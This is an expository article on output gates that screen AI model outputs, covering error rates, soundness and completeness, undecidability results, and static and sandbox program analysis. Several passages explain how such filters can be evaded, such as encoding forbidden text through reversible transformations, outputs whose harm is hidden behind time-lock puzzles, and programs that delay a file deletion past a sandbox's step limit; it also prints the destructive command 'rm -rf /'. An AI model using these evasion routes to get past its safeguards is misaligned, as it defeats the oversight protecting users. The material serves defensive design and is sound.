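# Classifiers that block AI outputs only on clear violations

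## What an output gate does and how it can be wrong

An output gate is an automatic check between an AI model and the person or machine that receives its output. It examines each answer, program or action before it takes effect, and either passes or blocks it. The policy is the set of outputs that the designer wants the gate to block. Researchers more often call these gates guardrails or guards. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists, as types of guardrail, banned phrases, classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories), a second language model that judges the first one's answer, and, for models that run code or operate other software, a monitor that inspects each action and can stop the run.

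All of these let some forbidden outputs through and block some harmless ones. A designer who cannot eliminate both errors has to decide how strong the evidence of a breach must be before the gate blocks an output. One option is to block only clear violations, meaning outputs for which that evidence meets a standard the designer stated in advance. Whether that is a good option depends on how often each error happens and how much harm it does, and it is hard to discuss either without a few exact terms.

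### Where the gate sits and what it judges

An output gate checks a model's response, while an input check reads the user's request before it reaches the model. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence for AI agents (models that plan and take actions through software), the output check is the last point of enforcement before a response reaches the user. A gate there can still stop a forbidden response after an attacker has influenced the agent. However, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that an output check takes more time and computation than an input check, because it must wait for the model's output and usually has more data to process.

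An output that passes the gate may go to a reader, an interpreter (a program that executes code) or a tool (a function that lets an agent act on the world outside it). The harm it can do depends on where it goes. For example, the shell command "rm -rf /" tells a computer to delete every file it can reach. A textbook might print the command to warn students about it, but the same text can wipe the machine if it is sent to a shell, the program that carries out typed commands.

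When the output is text for a reader, it can cause harm only through what the reader learns or does. The gate must therefore classify the text by its meaning, and a writer can express the same meaning in many ways.

A gate that checks code before it runs has access to the whole program but can't observe its effects. For many rules about effects, no algorithm can classify every program correctly.

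An action is a request to do one particular thing now. Kim and colleagues divide an agent's tools into those that retrieve information, such as by searching or reading a file, and those that change something, such as by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. A gate at this point can check the actual command and its target, but it can still judge them wrongly. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on intercepting agents' tool calls, points out that a general-purpose content classifier's verdict on the deletion command above will depend on the surrounding words, when what matters is that nobody can undo the deletion. A monitor is a check that watches a program's actions as it runs and can stop each one before it happens.

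### Two errors and four rates

A false positive is a permitted output that the gate blocks. A false negative, or miss, is a forbidden output that the gate passes. ("Positive" here means only that the gate blocked the output.) As an invented example, suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 break the policy, and a gate sorts them as follows.

| | Gate blocks | Gate passes | Total |
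|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of forbidden outputs that the gate blocks (here 900 of 1,000, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of permitted outputs that it blocks (990 of 99,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of blocked outputs that are forbidden (900 of 1,890, or about 48%). The base rate is the share of all outputs that are forbidden (1%).

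A false positive rate of 1% sounds strict, yet more than half of this gate's blocks are wrong. The reason is that permitted outputs outnumber forbidden ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of the large group is bigger than a large share of the small one. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Recall and the false positive rate each describe how the gate treats one group of outputs, but precision also depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. If r stays at 90% and f at 1%, raising the base rate to 10% increases precision to 91%, while lowering it to 0.1% reduces precision to about 8%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example using a hypothetical 100,000 interactions, of which 0.1% are attacks. A defence that stops 90% of those attacks and interferes with only one benign interaction in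 a thousand has a precision of 47.4%.

A designer can also use the formula to find the false positive rate needed for a target precision. If the base rate is 1% and recall is 90%, the false positive rate must be about 0.1% for nine in ten blocks to be correct, which is a tenth of the rate in the table.

Two of these inputs are hard to measure. Designers rarely know the base rate precisely, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. The paper also notes that designers can raise the effective base rate by checking only at high-value decision points, which improves precision without changing the detector. The false positive rate depends on which permitted outputs the testers chose. If they picked difficult ones, the gate may look worse than it would on ordinary traffic.

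Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is of little use here. A gate that passed everything would be more accurate than the gate in the table, with 99,000 right verdicts against 98,910.

When a gate blocks only on clear violations, the most important rate is precision, the share of blocked outputs that are actual violations. The false positive rate matters more to a user with a legitimate request, because it measures the chance that the gate will block a permitted output. Blocking only on clear violations lowers recall, since the gate misses every forbidden output that doesn't meet that standard.

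All of these counts depend on someone knowing the right verdict on each output, and often nobody quite does. Kim and colleagues attribute errors in both directions partly to unclear security criteria, and Amer and colleagues stress that a policy becomes a well-defined set of outputs only once someone specifies it. If two competent reviewers disagree about whether an answer breaks the rule, its row in the table is also in dispute, and a better gate will not resolve their disagreement.

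### Sound, complete and exact gates

An output gate is sound if it blocks every forbidden output (no false negatives), complete if it blocks no permitted output (no false positives), and exact if it is both sound and complete.

Either property is easy to obtain alone. A gate that blocks everything is sound. On the traffic in the table, it would have a recall of 100%, a false positive rate of 100% and a precision of 1%. A gate that passes everything is complete, with a false positive rate and a recall of zero. Its precision is undefined because it blocks nothing. Bertrand Meyer, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a bank that can stop all fraud by refusing every card payment. A designer needs to know how much of both properties a single gate can have, and for many policies an exact gate is not available.

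*Program Analysis*, a set of university lecture slides on tools that look for bugs, explains the value of soundness and completeness in terms of trust, and the same reasoning applies to output gates. A sound gate catches every violation, so one can trust it when it passes an output, but its blocks may be false alarms. A complete gate blocks only real violations, so one can trust its blocks, but it may miss some violations.

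Soundness and completeness are claims about every output the gate could face. A gate that caught all 1,000 forbidden outputs in a test would have a measured recall of 100%, but it might still miss the next one. Amer and colleagues therefore ask anyone who proposes a safeguard to separate proved guarantees from measured reliability. Most working gates are neither sound nor complete in the strict sense, and their designers can only report measured rates.

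### A warning about the word "sound"

Papers on such checks disagree about which property to call "sound" and which to call "complete". *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (Sestili, Snavely and VanHoudnos, 2018) uses the words as above, so a sound analysis of programs yields no false negatives and a complete one yields no false positives. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) presents a logic for proving that reported bugs are real, and calls it sound because it never justifies a false alarm and complete because every incorrect execution has a proof. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) notes that when every bug a tool reports is real, people who analyse programs without running them often call the tool complete, while people who test programs by running them sometimes call it sound.

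Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, traces the conflicting uses of "sound" to a definition borrowed from logic, under which an analysis is sound if its claims are true. The meaning therefore depends on what is being claimed. A verifier's claim is that a program has no errors, so a sound verifier must not miss any. A bug detector's claim is that the bugs it lists are real, so it is sound if it lists no false ones, while finding every bug makes it complete.

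Meyer shows that the same mistake can make an analysis either incomplete or unsound, depending on what the analysis is for. Suppose an analyser wrongly declares part of a program unreachable. If the analyser is a style checker that reports unreachable code, the programmer gets a false alarm, and the checker is incomplete. If it belongs to a compiler that deletes unreachable code, the compiler deletes something the program needs, and the analysis is unsound. Both terms therefore depend on someone first deciding which cases count as violations.

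Amer and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by calling a gate "permissive" where others would call it "complete". Below, a violation is any output that the policy forbids. A gate is "sound" if it blocks every violation and "complete" if it blocks only violations, regardless of the terms used in each source.

### What makes a violation clear

A "clear violation" can also be one that is proved, matched exactly, or judged very probable, and the methods behind these verdicts offer different assurances.

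A proof gives the strongest grounds for blocking an output. Moine and colleagues propose requiring a language model that reports a bug to attach a proof that shows step by step how the bug arises and that a separate program can check. A gate that blocked only on such proofs would have no false positives, provided that the formal rule matches its intended meaning and the mathematical model of the programming language is correct. An output with no such proof against it could still be forbidden, because the prover may have been unable to establish the violation.

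An exact match is certain in the narrower sense that the output definitely contains a listed string or pattern. Whether that is a breach depends on the policy. If the rule bans a phrase outright, the match settles the question, and Amer and colleagues count rules about banned phrasings among those that a gate can enforce exactly. But if the rule forbids instructions for making explosives and the list contains the word "detonator", the gate will wrongly block a safety manual for quarry workers that uses the word.

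The remaining sense is probabilistic. A classifier gives each output a score, and the gate blocks when the score passes a threshold. A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of a breach only if the scores are calibrated as probabilities, so that about 95 in every 100 outputs with that score are forbidden. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) distinguishes this from calibration of the operating point, which concerns the false positive rate and the recall at a fixed threshold. The gate in the table could have exactly its intended false positive rate of 1% and recall of 90%, and most of its blocks would still be mistakes. If a gate blocked only when a well-calibrated probability exceeded 95%, at least 95 in 100 of its blocks would be correct on average.

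Even then, the figure applies only to the kind of traffic on which it was checked. Suppose one output in ten was forbidden during testing, but only one in a thousand is forbidden in use. If forbidden and permitted outputs otherwise look the same as they did in the test, a score that meant a 95% chance of a violation now means about a 15% chance.

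## Why no gate can be right about every output

A gate can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, but for many policies about what a program does, no exact gate exists. Whether a program complies with such a policy is undecidable, which means that no procedure a computer could carry out will always finish with the correct answer for every program. This limit applies to hand-written rules, trained classifiers and language models acting as judges.

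### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten soon stops, while one that keeps adding one to a number runs forever. The halting problem is to tell, from the text of any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing's 1936 work showed that no algorithm can do this for every program and input.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose someone has written a tester that is always right about whether a program stops. We can then write a program that runs the tester on the program's own text and does the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict is "stops", the program enters an endless loop, and if the verdict is "runs forever", it stops at once. The tester is wrong about this program either way. Anyone could write such a program for any tester, so no tester is right about every program.

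Running the program doesn't solve the problem. If it stops, an observer will eventually see it stop. But if it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never, and the observer has no general way to know which.

### From stopping to deleting a file

Suppose a policy forbids any program that deletes a certain file. Take any computation at all, and write a program that carries out two steps in order:

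1. Simulate the computation without touching any files.
2. Delete the file.

The program reaches step 2 only if step 1 finishes, so it breaks the policy exactly when the computation in step 1 halts. If a gate judged every program of this form correctly, anyone could solve the halting problem by putting a computation into step 1, submitting the program and reading the verdict. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no gate can judge all of these programs correctly.

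The gate can read every line of the program, but it may still be unable to determine whether step 1 ends. Suppose step 1 tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and ends only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is that no such number exists. A gate might guess correctly about this program, but to be reliably right about all such programs, it would need a method for settling every mathematical question that someone can phrase as a search.

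A designer could set the gate to block every program that runs an open-ended computation before a deletion. That would be a reasonable way to avoid misses, but it would cause false positives, because the gate would also block programs whose computation never ends and which therefore never delete anything.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the argument beyond deleting files to almost every question about what programs compute. His version concerns the results a program returns. Amer and colleagues restate it for the actions a program performs, because a program can do harm without ever returning a result.

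In their version, a policy is behavioural if it judges a program only by its actions, so two programs that act the same way on every input are either both forbidden or both permitted. Every behavioural policy that forbids some programs and permits others is undecidable.

The proof reuses the two-step program. Suppose first that the policy permits a program that does nothing. We can then take any forbidden program and write a new one that simulates an arbitrary computation before behaving like the forbidden program. The new program breaks the policy exactly when the computation ends. If the policy instead forbids doing nothing, perhaps because every program must write a log entry, we use a permitted program for the second step, and the new program complies exactly when the computation ends. In both cases, an exact gate would solve the halting problem.

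Rules about a program's text are not behavioural, and neither are rules about its running time, because two programs can perform the same actions at different speeds. Some of these rules are easy to enforce. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) give the example of "terminates within 100 steps", which a checker can enforce before the program runs. A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, so the checker can try every possible input of that length. No checker can exactly enforce the rule "eventually terminates", which has no step limit. More generally, they show that the policies a checker can enforce exactly before a program runs are the decidable ones. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since such a checker is itself an algorithm that decides the policy.

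### The same limit in virus detection

Security researchers faced this problem decades before language models. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, treated a virus as a program that infects other programs and asked whether a detector could recognise every virus by examining its text. To prove that none could, he described a program that runs the detector on itself and infects others only if the verdict is "not a virus". The detector is therefore wrong about that program, just as the halting tester was wrong about the program that did the opposite of its verdict.

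Cohen still thought detection could be useful. Any particular virus can be caught by some check, such as a search for a known first line, but another virus can always defeat that check, in this case by having a different first line. He suggested that defenders might accept some false alarms and missed viruses in order to catch many others, and might report unusual events once they passed a threshold. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends looking for methods that work well in practice.

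### A theorem about output gates

Amer and colleagues apply these older results to the outputs of a language model. Their paper is a preprint (version 0.1, dated November 5, 2026), but the proof of its central theorem is short enough to check by hand. They acknowledge that several of their results are close to known ones, and present the theorem as the output-gate counterpart of what Hamlen and colleagues proved about checking programs.

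The theorem rests on three assumptions. The model can emit any finite string, meaning that for every string there is some prompt and some set of random choices that produces it. The policy is a fixed set of forbidden strings. The gate is an algorithm that receives the prompt and the output and always returns a verdict. Under these assumptions:

- An exact gate exists if and only if the policy is decidable.
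- If the policy is undecidable, every gate gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. Every sound gate blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and every complete gate passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

One direction of the first claim is easy to prove. If an algorithm decides the policy, a gate can run that algorithm and block every forbidden output.

For the other direction, suppose an exact gate exists. The gate takes a prompt as well as an output, and it is guaranteed to be right only about outputs that the model can produce from that prompt. To find out whether a string w is forbidden, we therefore try prompts and random choices one after another until the model produces w. The search must end, since the model can emit any string. Running the gate on w and the prompt we found then gives the correct verdict. This works for every w, so the policy is decidable.

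Any gate for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, adding a list of the misjudged strings and reversing the verdict on each would produce a procedure that is right about every string, and the policy would be decidable. This holds even if nobody knows what is on the list, because the list only has to exist. A sound gate never passes a forbidden output, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones. A complete gate's mistakes are all forbidden outputs that it passes, and there are infinitely many of those too.

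The theorem applies equally to both kinds of error, so it isn't a reason to prefer one to the other. A gate that blocks only proven violations will miss infinitely many others, and one that catches every violation will also block infinitely many harmless outputs. Better engineering may make errors rarer in ordinary use, but it can't reduce them to a finite list that someone could patch.

Amer and colleagues also rule out three possible ways around the limit.

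Letting the gate make random choices does not remove this limit. If a policy is undecidable, every randomised gate that always finishes is wrong at least half the time on some output. Suppose a gate were right more than half the time on every output. One could then follow every possible sequence of coin tosses, calculate the exact probability that the gate blocks a given output, and block the output whenever that probability exceeded one half. This procedure would be right about every output, which is impossible because the policy is undecidable.

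Another approach is to let anyone propose a gate and have a program certify whether it is sound. No program can do this for every proposed gate if the policy forbids infinitely many strings. For any computation, one can write a gate that passes an output exactly when the computation stops within as many steps as the output has characters. If the computation never stops, this gate blocks everything and is sound. If it stops after 1,000 steps, the gate passes every output of 1,000 characters or more, including some forbidden ones, so it is unsound. A program that could always tell sound gates from unsound ones would therefore solve the halting problem. It may still be possible to prove that a particular gate is sound.

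A model that never emits a forbidden program would need no gate, but it would have to leave out infinitely many permitted programs, because no algorithm can list all the programs that never delete the file.

### How far the theorem reaches

The impossibility result holds even if a model cannot emit every string, as long as it can emit every two-step program that simulates a computation and then deletes the file. Amer and colleagues warn that anyone who applies the result to a real system must still justify this weaker assumption, and that giving a model unlimited memory does not establish it.

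The theorem also applies only to policies that someone has shown to be undecidable, which is hard to show for policies about ordinary prose. Amer and colleagues give two examples that go beyond programs. One policy forbids every false statement of arithmetic and no true one. It is undecidable by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, although the corresponding policy for statements that involve only addition is decidable. The other policy forbids messages that would lead a recipient to a harmful action, assuming a recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly and has unlimited time and memory. No human reader is like that, and Amer and colleagues state that the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

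Nobody has proved that an exact gate is impossible for a rule such as "give no advice that would help a burglar". The mathematics doesn't apply to such a rule until reviewers agree on which answers it forbids.

### Outputs of limited length

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply Rice's theorem to outputs that describe programs. If a provider permits or forbids a program according to what it computes, no algorithm can identify all the permitted descriptions. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real machines, which have limited memory and run models that stop after a certain number of tokens (words or fragments of words). But they add that the long struggle to detect malware shows how hard the practical problem is.

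Their second theorem is meant to cover outputs of limited length. It concerns reversible transformations, which rewrite a text in such a way that someone who knows the rule can recover the original. The theorem has three premises:

- If a text is forbidden, any reversibly transformed version of it is also forbidden for a recipient who can undo the transformation.
- The model can apply whatever transformation the user describes.
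- The user may know how to undo any transformation, and the gate does not know which ones.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the provider must either permit every output or forbid every output. If some outputs were permitted and others forbidden, a reversible transformation could turn some forbidden text into a permitted one. The gate could not rule out that the permitted text was an encoded version of the forbidden one that the user could decode. By the first premise, the permitted text would then have to be forbidden, which is a contradiction.

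The conclusion is extreme because the premises treat a mere possibility as a breach. Under them, a gate must block an ordinary weather report because some user might hold a key that turns it into something dangerous. A provider that wanted its gate to block only on strong evidence would reject that standard. But the theorem does show that an output can carry information its text alone does not reveal, and that a gate reading only the output may have no evidence to act on.

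Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge several of the limits. Models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, so the second premise may fail, although it is more plausible for models that can run code. An attacker usually doesn't know which outputs the provider permits. The strict result also doesn't cover a gate that checks the user's request along with the answer, since the request may contain the instruction to transform the text.

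This second theorem is compatible with Amer and colleagues' finding that an exact gate always exists when outputs have a maximum length, because the two papers define the policy differently. Amer and colleagues define it as a fixed set of strings. Glukhov and colleagues allow the same string to be forbidden for one recipient and permitted for another, depending on what each can decode.

### When an exact gate exists but takes too long

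Even where an exact gate exists, it may be too slow to use. Spinellis proved that reliably recognising a virus of limited length that rewrites itself as it spreads is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. In his proof, each new copy of a virus tests another combination of true and false values in a logical formula. Recognising one possible descendant of the virus then means finding out whether any combination makes the formula true, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

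Spinellis also described a much faster detector, which flags every program with the same general form as the virus and runs in time proportional to the program's length. It is sound, because it never misses the virus, but not complete, because it also flags some programs the virus could never produce. He thought users would tolerate these false alarms, because harmless programs rarely match the pattern of a known virus.

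Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) reach a stronger result about language models in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, but it depends on the unproved cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but nobody can solve it without a chosen amount of computation, even with many computers working at once.

In Ball and colleagues' setup, a function assigns every output a level of harm. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this function while the system is in use, though both may have learned from examples of harmful and harmless outputs. Ball and colleagues show that for every language model there is a second model, about as fast as the first, and a harm function under which the second model's outputs are harmful. No efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart, even if it is allowed to run for longer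 than the model. A filter is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. To recognize the harmful outputs, the filter would have to solve a puzzle that it does not have time to solve. Amer and colleagues cite the result as evidence that efficient filters can be impossible even where exact ones exist.

The theorem establishes that such a model and harm function exist, and both are artificial. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct for a related theorem, on filtering prompts, may behave in a contrived way. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have later led to real attacks, and cite the theft of more than $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts. They also point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their wider conclusion, that filters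 outside a model cannot make it safe, is convincing only for harms that a filter cannot recognise in the time available, so it has little bearing on a gate that looks for a working password in a reply.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorem of Amer and colleagues does not apply if outputs have a maximum length. There are then only finitely many outputs, and an exact gate could in principle be a table that lists the right verdict for each. The table exists even if nobody knows how to fill it in. For the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the correct entry is either "block" or "pass", and one of the two possible tables contains it.

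For an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the exact gate for every length limit. If one could, we could decide whether any string was forbidden by producing the gate for its length and running it. A table listing the verdict for every output would also be enormous, since a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^4,699 different outputs of 1,000 tokens. But an exact gate may not need a lot of computation or storage, because a short program can sometimes calculate the same verdicts, as a search for banned phrases does.

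A known limit on running time also makes an exact gate possible. If every program the model emits must finish within a number of steps that the gate can calculate from the program's text, the gate can run the program in isolation on a given input and check whether it would delete the file. Restricting the format of the programs doesn't help unless it also limits what they can compute.

Most importantly for a working gate, the theorem sets no minimum for the average error. It concerns the number of strings a gate misjudges, and even an infinite set of strings can have a tiny total probability. Amer and colleagues show this for any policy and any fixed distribution of outputs.

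Choose a small number d, such as 1%. List the possible outputs from most to least probable, and add up their probabilities until the total exceeds 1 − d. This takes only finitely many outputs, because all the probabilities sum to 1. Call these outputs the common set. Consider a gate that passes the permitted members of the common set and blocks everything else.

This gate is sound, because everything it passes is permitted. It blocks a permitted output only if it is outside the common set, and the probability of drawing such an output is less than d. For example, suppose the most common output has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. The first seven have a total probability of 127/128, or about 99.2%. A gate that classifies those seven correctly and blocks all the others will block a permitted output less than 1% of the time.

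The same reasoning produces a complete gate. It blocks the forbidden members of the common set and passes everything else, so it never blocks a permitted output, and the probability that it misses a violation is less than d. But that probability is a share of all outputs, and violations may be rare. If one output in a thousand is forbidden, d must be at most one in ten thousand to guarantee a recall of at least 90%.

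For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can build all these gates. If an algorithm could take any finite set of outputs and return the matching gate, one could test whether any string was permitted by requesting a gate for that string alone and checking whether the gate passed it. The policy would then be decidable. The proof that good gates exist does not provide a way to find the right verdicts. A designer also cannot list the common outputs of a real model, because the model rarely repeats a long answer word for word. A practical gate has to generalise from known cases to new ones, and only measurement can show how often it does so correctly.

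Research on the halting problem supports the view that an undecidable question can be easy in most cases. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set "almost decidable" if an algorithm can settle membership for every input in some recognisable region, and that region's share of all inputs approaches 100% as the inputs get larger. Some undecidable sets have this property. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves a result of this kind for Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of computers. A fast algorithm can settle whether a program stops for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the programs grow. Some of these cases are trivial, such as the roughly 13.5% of large random programs that never stop because they contain no instruction leading to the halting state. But randomly generated programs are not much like the programs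 people ask a language model to write, so these percentages are weak evidence about a real gate.

Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* comes closer to a usable rule. It assumes a computable probability distribution over running times and shows how to compute a time limit after which a program still running has less than a chosen chance of ever stopping, such as one in 1,000. A gate could run each two-step deletion program in isolation up to that limit and block it only if it reached the deletion. The gate would never block a harmless program of this kind, and under the assumed distribution, fewer than one in 1,000 of the programs still running at the limit would go on to delete the file. However, an attacker who knew the limit could write a program that waited a little longer before deleting the file, so a low average error rate does not cap the damage from deliberate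 attacks.

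## Checks that make only one kind of error

Every gate for an undecidable policy makes errors, but its designer can limit them to one kind without blocking or passing everything. The method depends on which kind of error is allowed, because showing that a program does harm takes different evidence from showing that it is safe.

### Confirming harm and confirming safety

Under the earlier policy that forbids deleting a certain file, anyone can confirm a violation by running the program until it deletes the file. As with halting, waiting can't confirm that the program will never do so.

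Amer and colleagues derive this asymmetry from their version of Rice's theorem. One procedure can confirm every harmful program, but no procedure can confirm every safe one. If some procedure did confirm every safe program, we could start it alongside the run that waits for the deletion. Every program is either harmful or safe, so one of the two would eventually finish. Together they would decide the policy, which no algorithm can do.

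The result also holds for a policy that forbids any program that deletes the file on at least one input. There are infinitely many inputs, and the program may run forever on the first, so we can't wait for it to finish one input before trying the next. Instead, we run it for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If any input leads to a deletion, we eventually observe the deletion.

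Many programs are easy to confirm as safe. A short inspection proves that a program that only adds two numbers and prints the sum deletes nothing. The impossibility result rules out only a procedure that would work for all safe programs.

### Running the program first

The time-limited gate described earlier relies on this asymmetry. It runs each program for at most N steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a deletion does no damage. The gate is complete because it blocks a program only if the program attempts the deletion. It is also exact for the narrower policy "does not delete the file within N steps on this input".

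For the original policy, the gate misses every program that makes its first deletion after step N. Raising N has limited benefit, because a program of a few lines can count to 10^18 before it deletes anything. At a billion steps a second, the gate would have to run that program for about 32 years to reach the deletion. No single value of N is large enough to catch every harmful program, although some value is large enough for each one.

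The gate also misses programs that misbehave only on untested inputs. A script that deletes the file only on 1 January will pass a test in October unless the tester changes the date in the sandbox.

A gate that tests programs in a sandbox is guaranteed to avoid false positives only if the test run matches what would happen in use. Suppose a cleanup script deletes a protected file only when the disk is nearly full, and the sandbox has a very small disk. The script deletes the file in the sandbox but would never do so on the user's computer, so the gate blocks a permitted program. A monitor avoids this mismatch by watching the real run.

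Lecture slides by Monniaux (2011), *Abstract interpretation*, say that automatic program analysis is possible only if at least one of six conditions holds: a person helps, the programs belong to a restricted class, memory is finite, the number of steps is finite, the analysis may give false positives, or it may give false negatives. The bounded run relies on allowing false negatives. A gate that must not miss anything has to accept false positives instead, which requires a different method.

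### Reasoning about more than the program can do

Testing cannot prove that a program never breaks a rule, because there may be infinitely many possible runs. A sound gate has to account for all of them. Over-approximation does this by reasoning about a simpler set of behaviours that includes every real one and usually some that cannot happen. If nothing in this larger set breaks the rule, no real run does, but a violation found in it may be one that cannot happen.

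Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a general theory of how to construct such sets. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* pictures each run as a curve of the program's variables over time. An analyser calculates a region that is certain to cover all the curves, rather than tracing each one, and checks whether that region touches anything forbidden.

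The following loop sets the cells of the array `a` to zero. The array has ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, and the user chooses the whole number `n`.

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    a[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

Suppose the policy forbids any program that can write to a cell that does not exist, because such a write can corrupt other data in memory. An interval analysis records only the lowest and highest values each variable might have.

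Suppose first that the program has already rejected any n outside the range 0 to 10. Before the first pass, i lies in the interval [0, 0]. After one pass it may be 0 or 1, so the interval grows to [0, 1], then to [0, 2], and so on. To make sure the analysis ends, the analyser soon jumps to [0, ∞), a step called widening. But the program writes to the array only when i is less than n, and n is at most 10, so at the moment of writing i lies in [0, 9], and all of those cells exist. The analyser has proved the program safe for all eleven values of n without running it.

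If the program does not check n, the interval for i when it writes is [0, ∞), and the analyser raises an alarm. The alarm is correct, since entering 11 makes the program write to cell 10.

Now consider a loop that moves in steps of two and stops when i equals 10.

```
i = 0
while i != 10:
    a[i] = 0
    i = i + 2
```

Here i takes the values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the loop stops at 10, so the program is safe. The interval analysis fails to prove this, even without widening. After five passes its interval is [0, 10], which the test i ≠ 10 trims to [0, 9]. That interval still contains 9, a value that i never takes, and 9 + 2 is 11. Since 11 also passes the test, the analyser reports a possible write to cell 11, which is a false alarm. An analyser that also recorded whether i was even would avoid this mistake, but it would still raise false alarms on other safe programs.

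A false alarm can also come from the way the analyser searches for an interval. Monniaux (2023), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, describes a counter that starts at 0, rises by one at a time and returns to 0 after 42. The rule to prove is that it stays below 1,000. The interval [0, 42] would prove this, but widening skips past it to [0, ∞), which does not. The analysis succeeds with less precise information about the starting value. If the counter may start anywhere between 0 and 42, the first interval already covers every later value. Monniaux warns that such behaviour may surprise users. In an output gate, two harmless programs with the same range of values could receive different verdicts.

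Despite such failures, the approach works on demanding software. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2018) reports that the analyser Astrée can prove the absence of run-time errors in safety-critical programs such as those of Airbus. A gate that passes only what such an analyser proves safe is sound, as long as the analyser covers every behaviour.

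### Reasoning about less than the program can do

A gate that blocks only on proof needs a guarantee that any violation it finds can really happen. Under-approximation provides this by checking only behaviours the program really has, though it may skip some of them. The simplest example is a sandbox run, which checks only one execution.

*Incorrectness Logic* (O'Hearn, 2020) gives rules for proving that a bug exists across many inputs at once. O'Hearn observed that programmers already reason this way informally, for example when they ask whether a program will crash on a long string without a particular string in mind.

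His logic mirrors one that Tony Hoare published in 1969 for proving programs correct. A statement in either logic is a triple of a condition P on the state before some code runs, the code c, and a condition Q on the state afterwards. Let post(c, P) be the set of states that c can reach from a state satisfying P.

- Hoare's triple {P} c {Q} means post(c, P) ⊆ Q. Every state that the code can reach satisfies Q.
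- O'Hearn's triple [P] c [Q] means Q ⊆ post(c, P). The code can reach every state that satisfies Q.

Q may include states that never occur in Hoare's triple, whereas in O'Hearn's it may omit states that do occur but must not include any that don't. O'Hearn also labels Q with "ok" if the code ends normally and "er" if it ends in an error.

With Hoare's logic, we can prove that the first loop above never writes outside the array if i starts at 0 and n is at most 10. We first show that 0 ≤ i ≤ 10 holds before the first pass and that each pass preserves it. Inside the loop, i is also less than n, so it is at most 9 whenever the program writes.

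With incorrectness logic, we can prove that the loop goes wrong when n is too large:

[i = 0 and n > 10] loop [er: i = 10 and n > 10 and all ten cells are 0]

The triple means that for every n above 10, the loop can reach an error with i equal to 10. To prove it, we follow ten passes, each of which sets one cell to zero and raises i by one. The next pass fails when it writes to cell 10, which doesn't exist. A sandbox test with n = 5 would have missed the error, and a test with n = 11 would have shown it only for that value.

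The triple would be false without the condition that all ten cells are 0, because Q would then include states the loop can't reach, such as one in which i is 10 and cell 3 contains a 7. *Program Analysis*, which reproduces parts of O'Hearn's paper, includes a slide of his that compares proofs of correctness with proofs of incorrectness. A proof of correctness must cover every path through the program but can omit details along the way, while a proof of incorrectness can skip whole paths but must keep the details of the ones it covers.

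O'Hearn's "principle of denial" connects the two logics. If an incorrectness triple shows that a program can reach a state outside Q from a starting state that satisfies P, then Hoare's triple {P} c {Q} is false. The error at i = 10 therefore refutes the claim that the loop is safe for every n, whatever the rest of the program does.

Bug-finding tools can run faster if they don't have to track every path through a program. Infer.Pulse, an analyser for C++ programs, keeps a list of the alternative states that a program might be in and limits its length. *Keynote Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* compares limits of 20 and 50 alternatives, following each loop for five passes in both cases. The lower limit made the analysis 2.75 times faster and still found 97% of the issues. Dropping alternatives can cause misses but not false alarms. The limit on passes can also cause misses. A search that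 stopped after five passes of our loop would miss the bad write on the eleventh. *Program Analysis* presents a rule that avoids this problem by proving a general step, such as that one pass takes i from any value k to k + 1.

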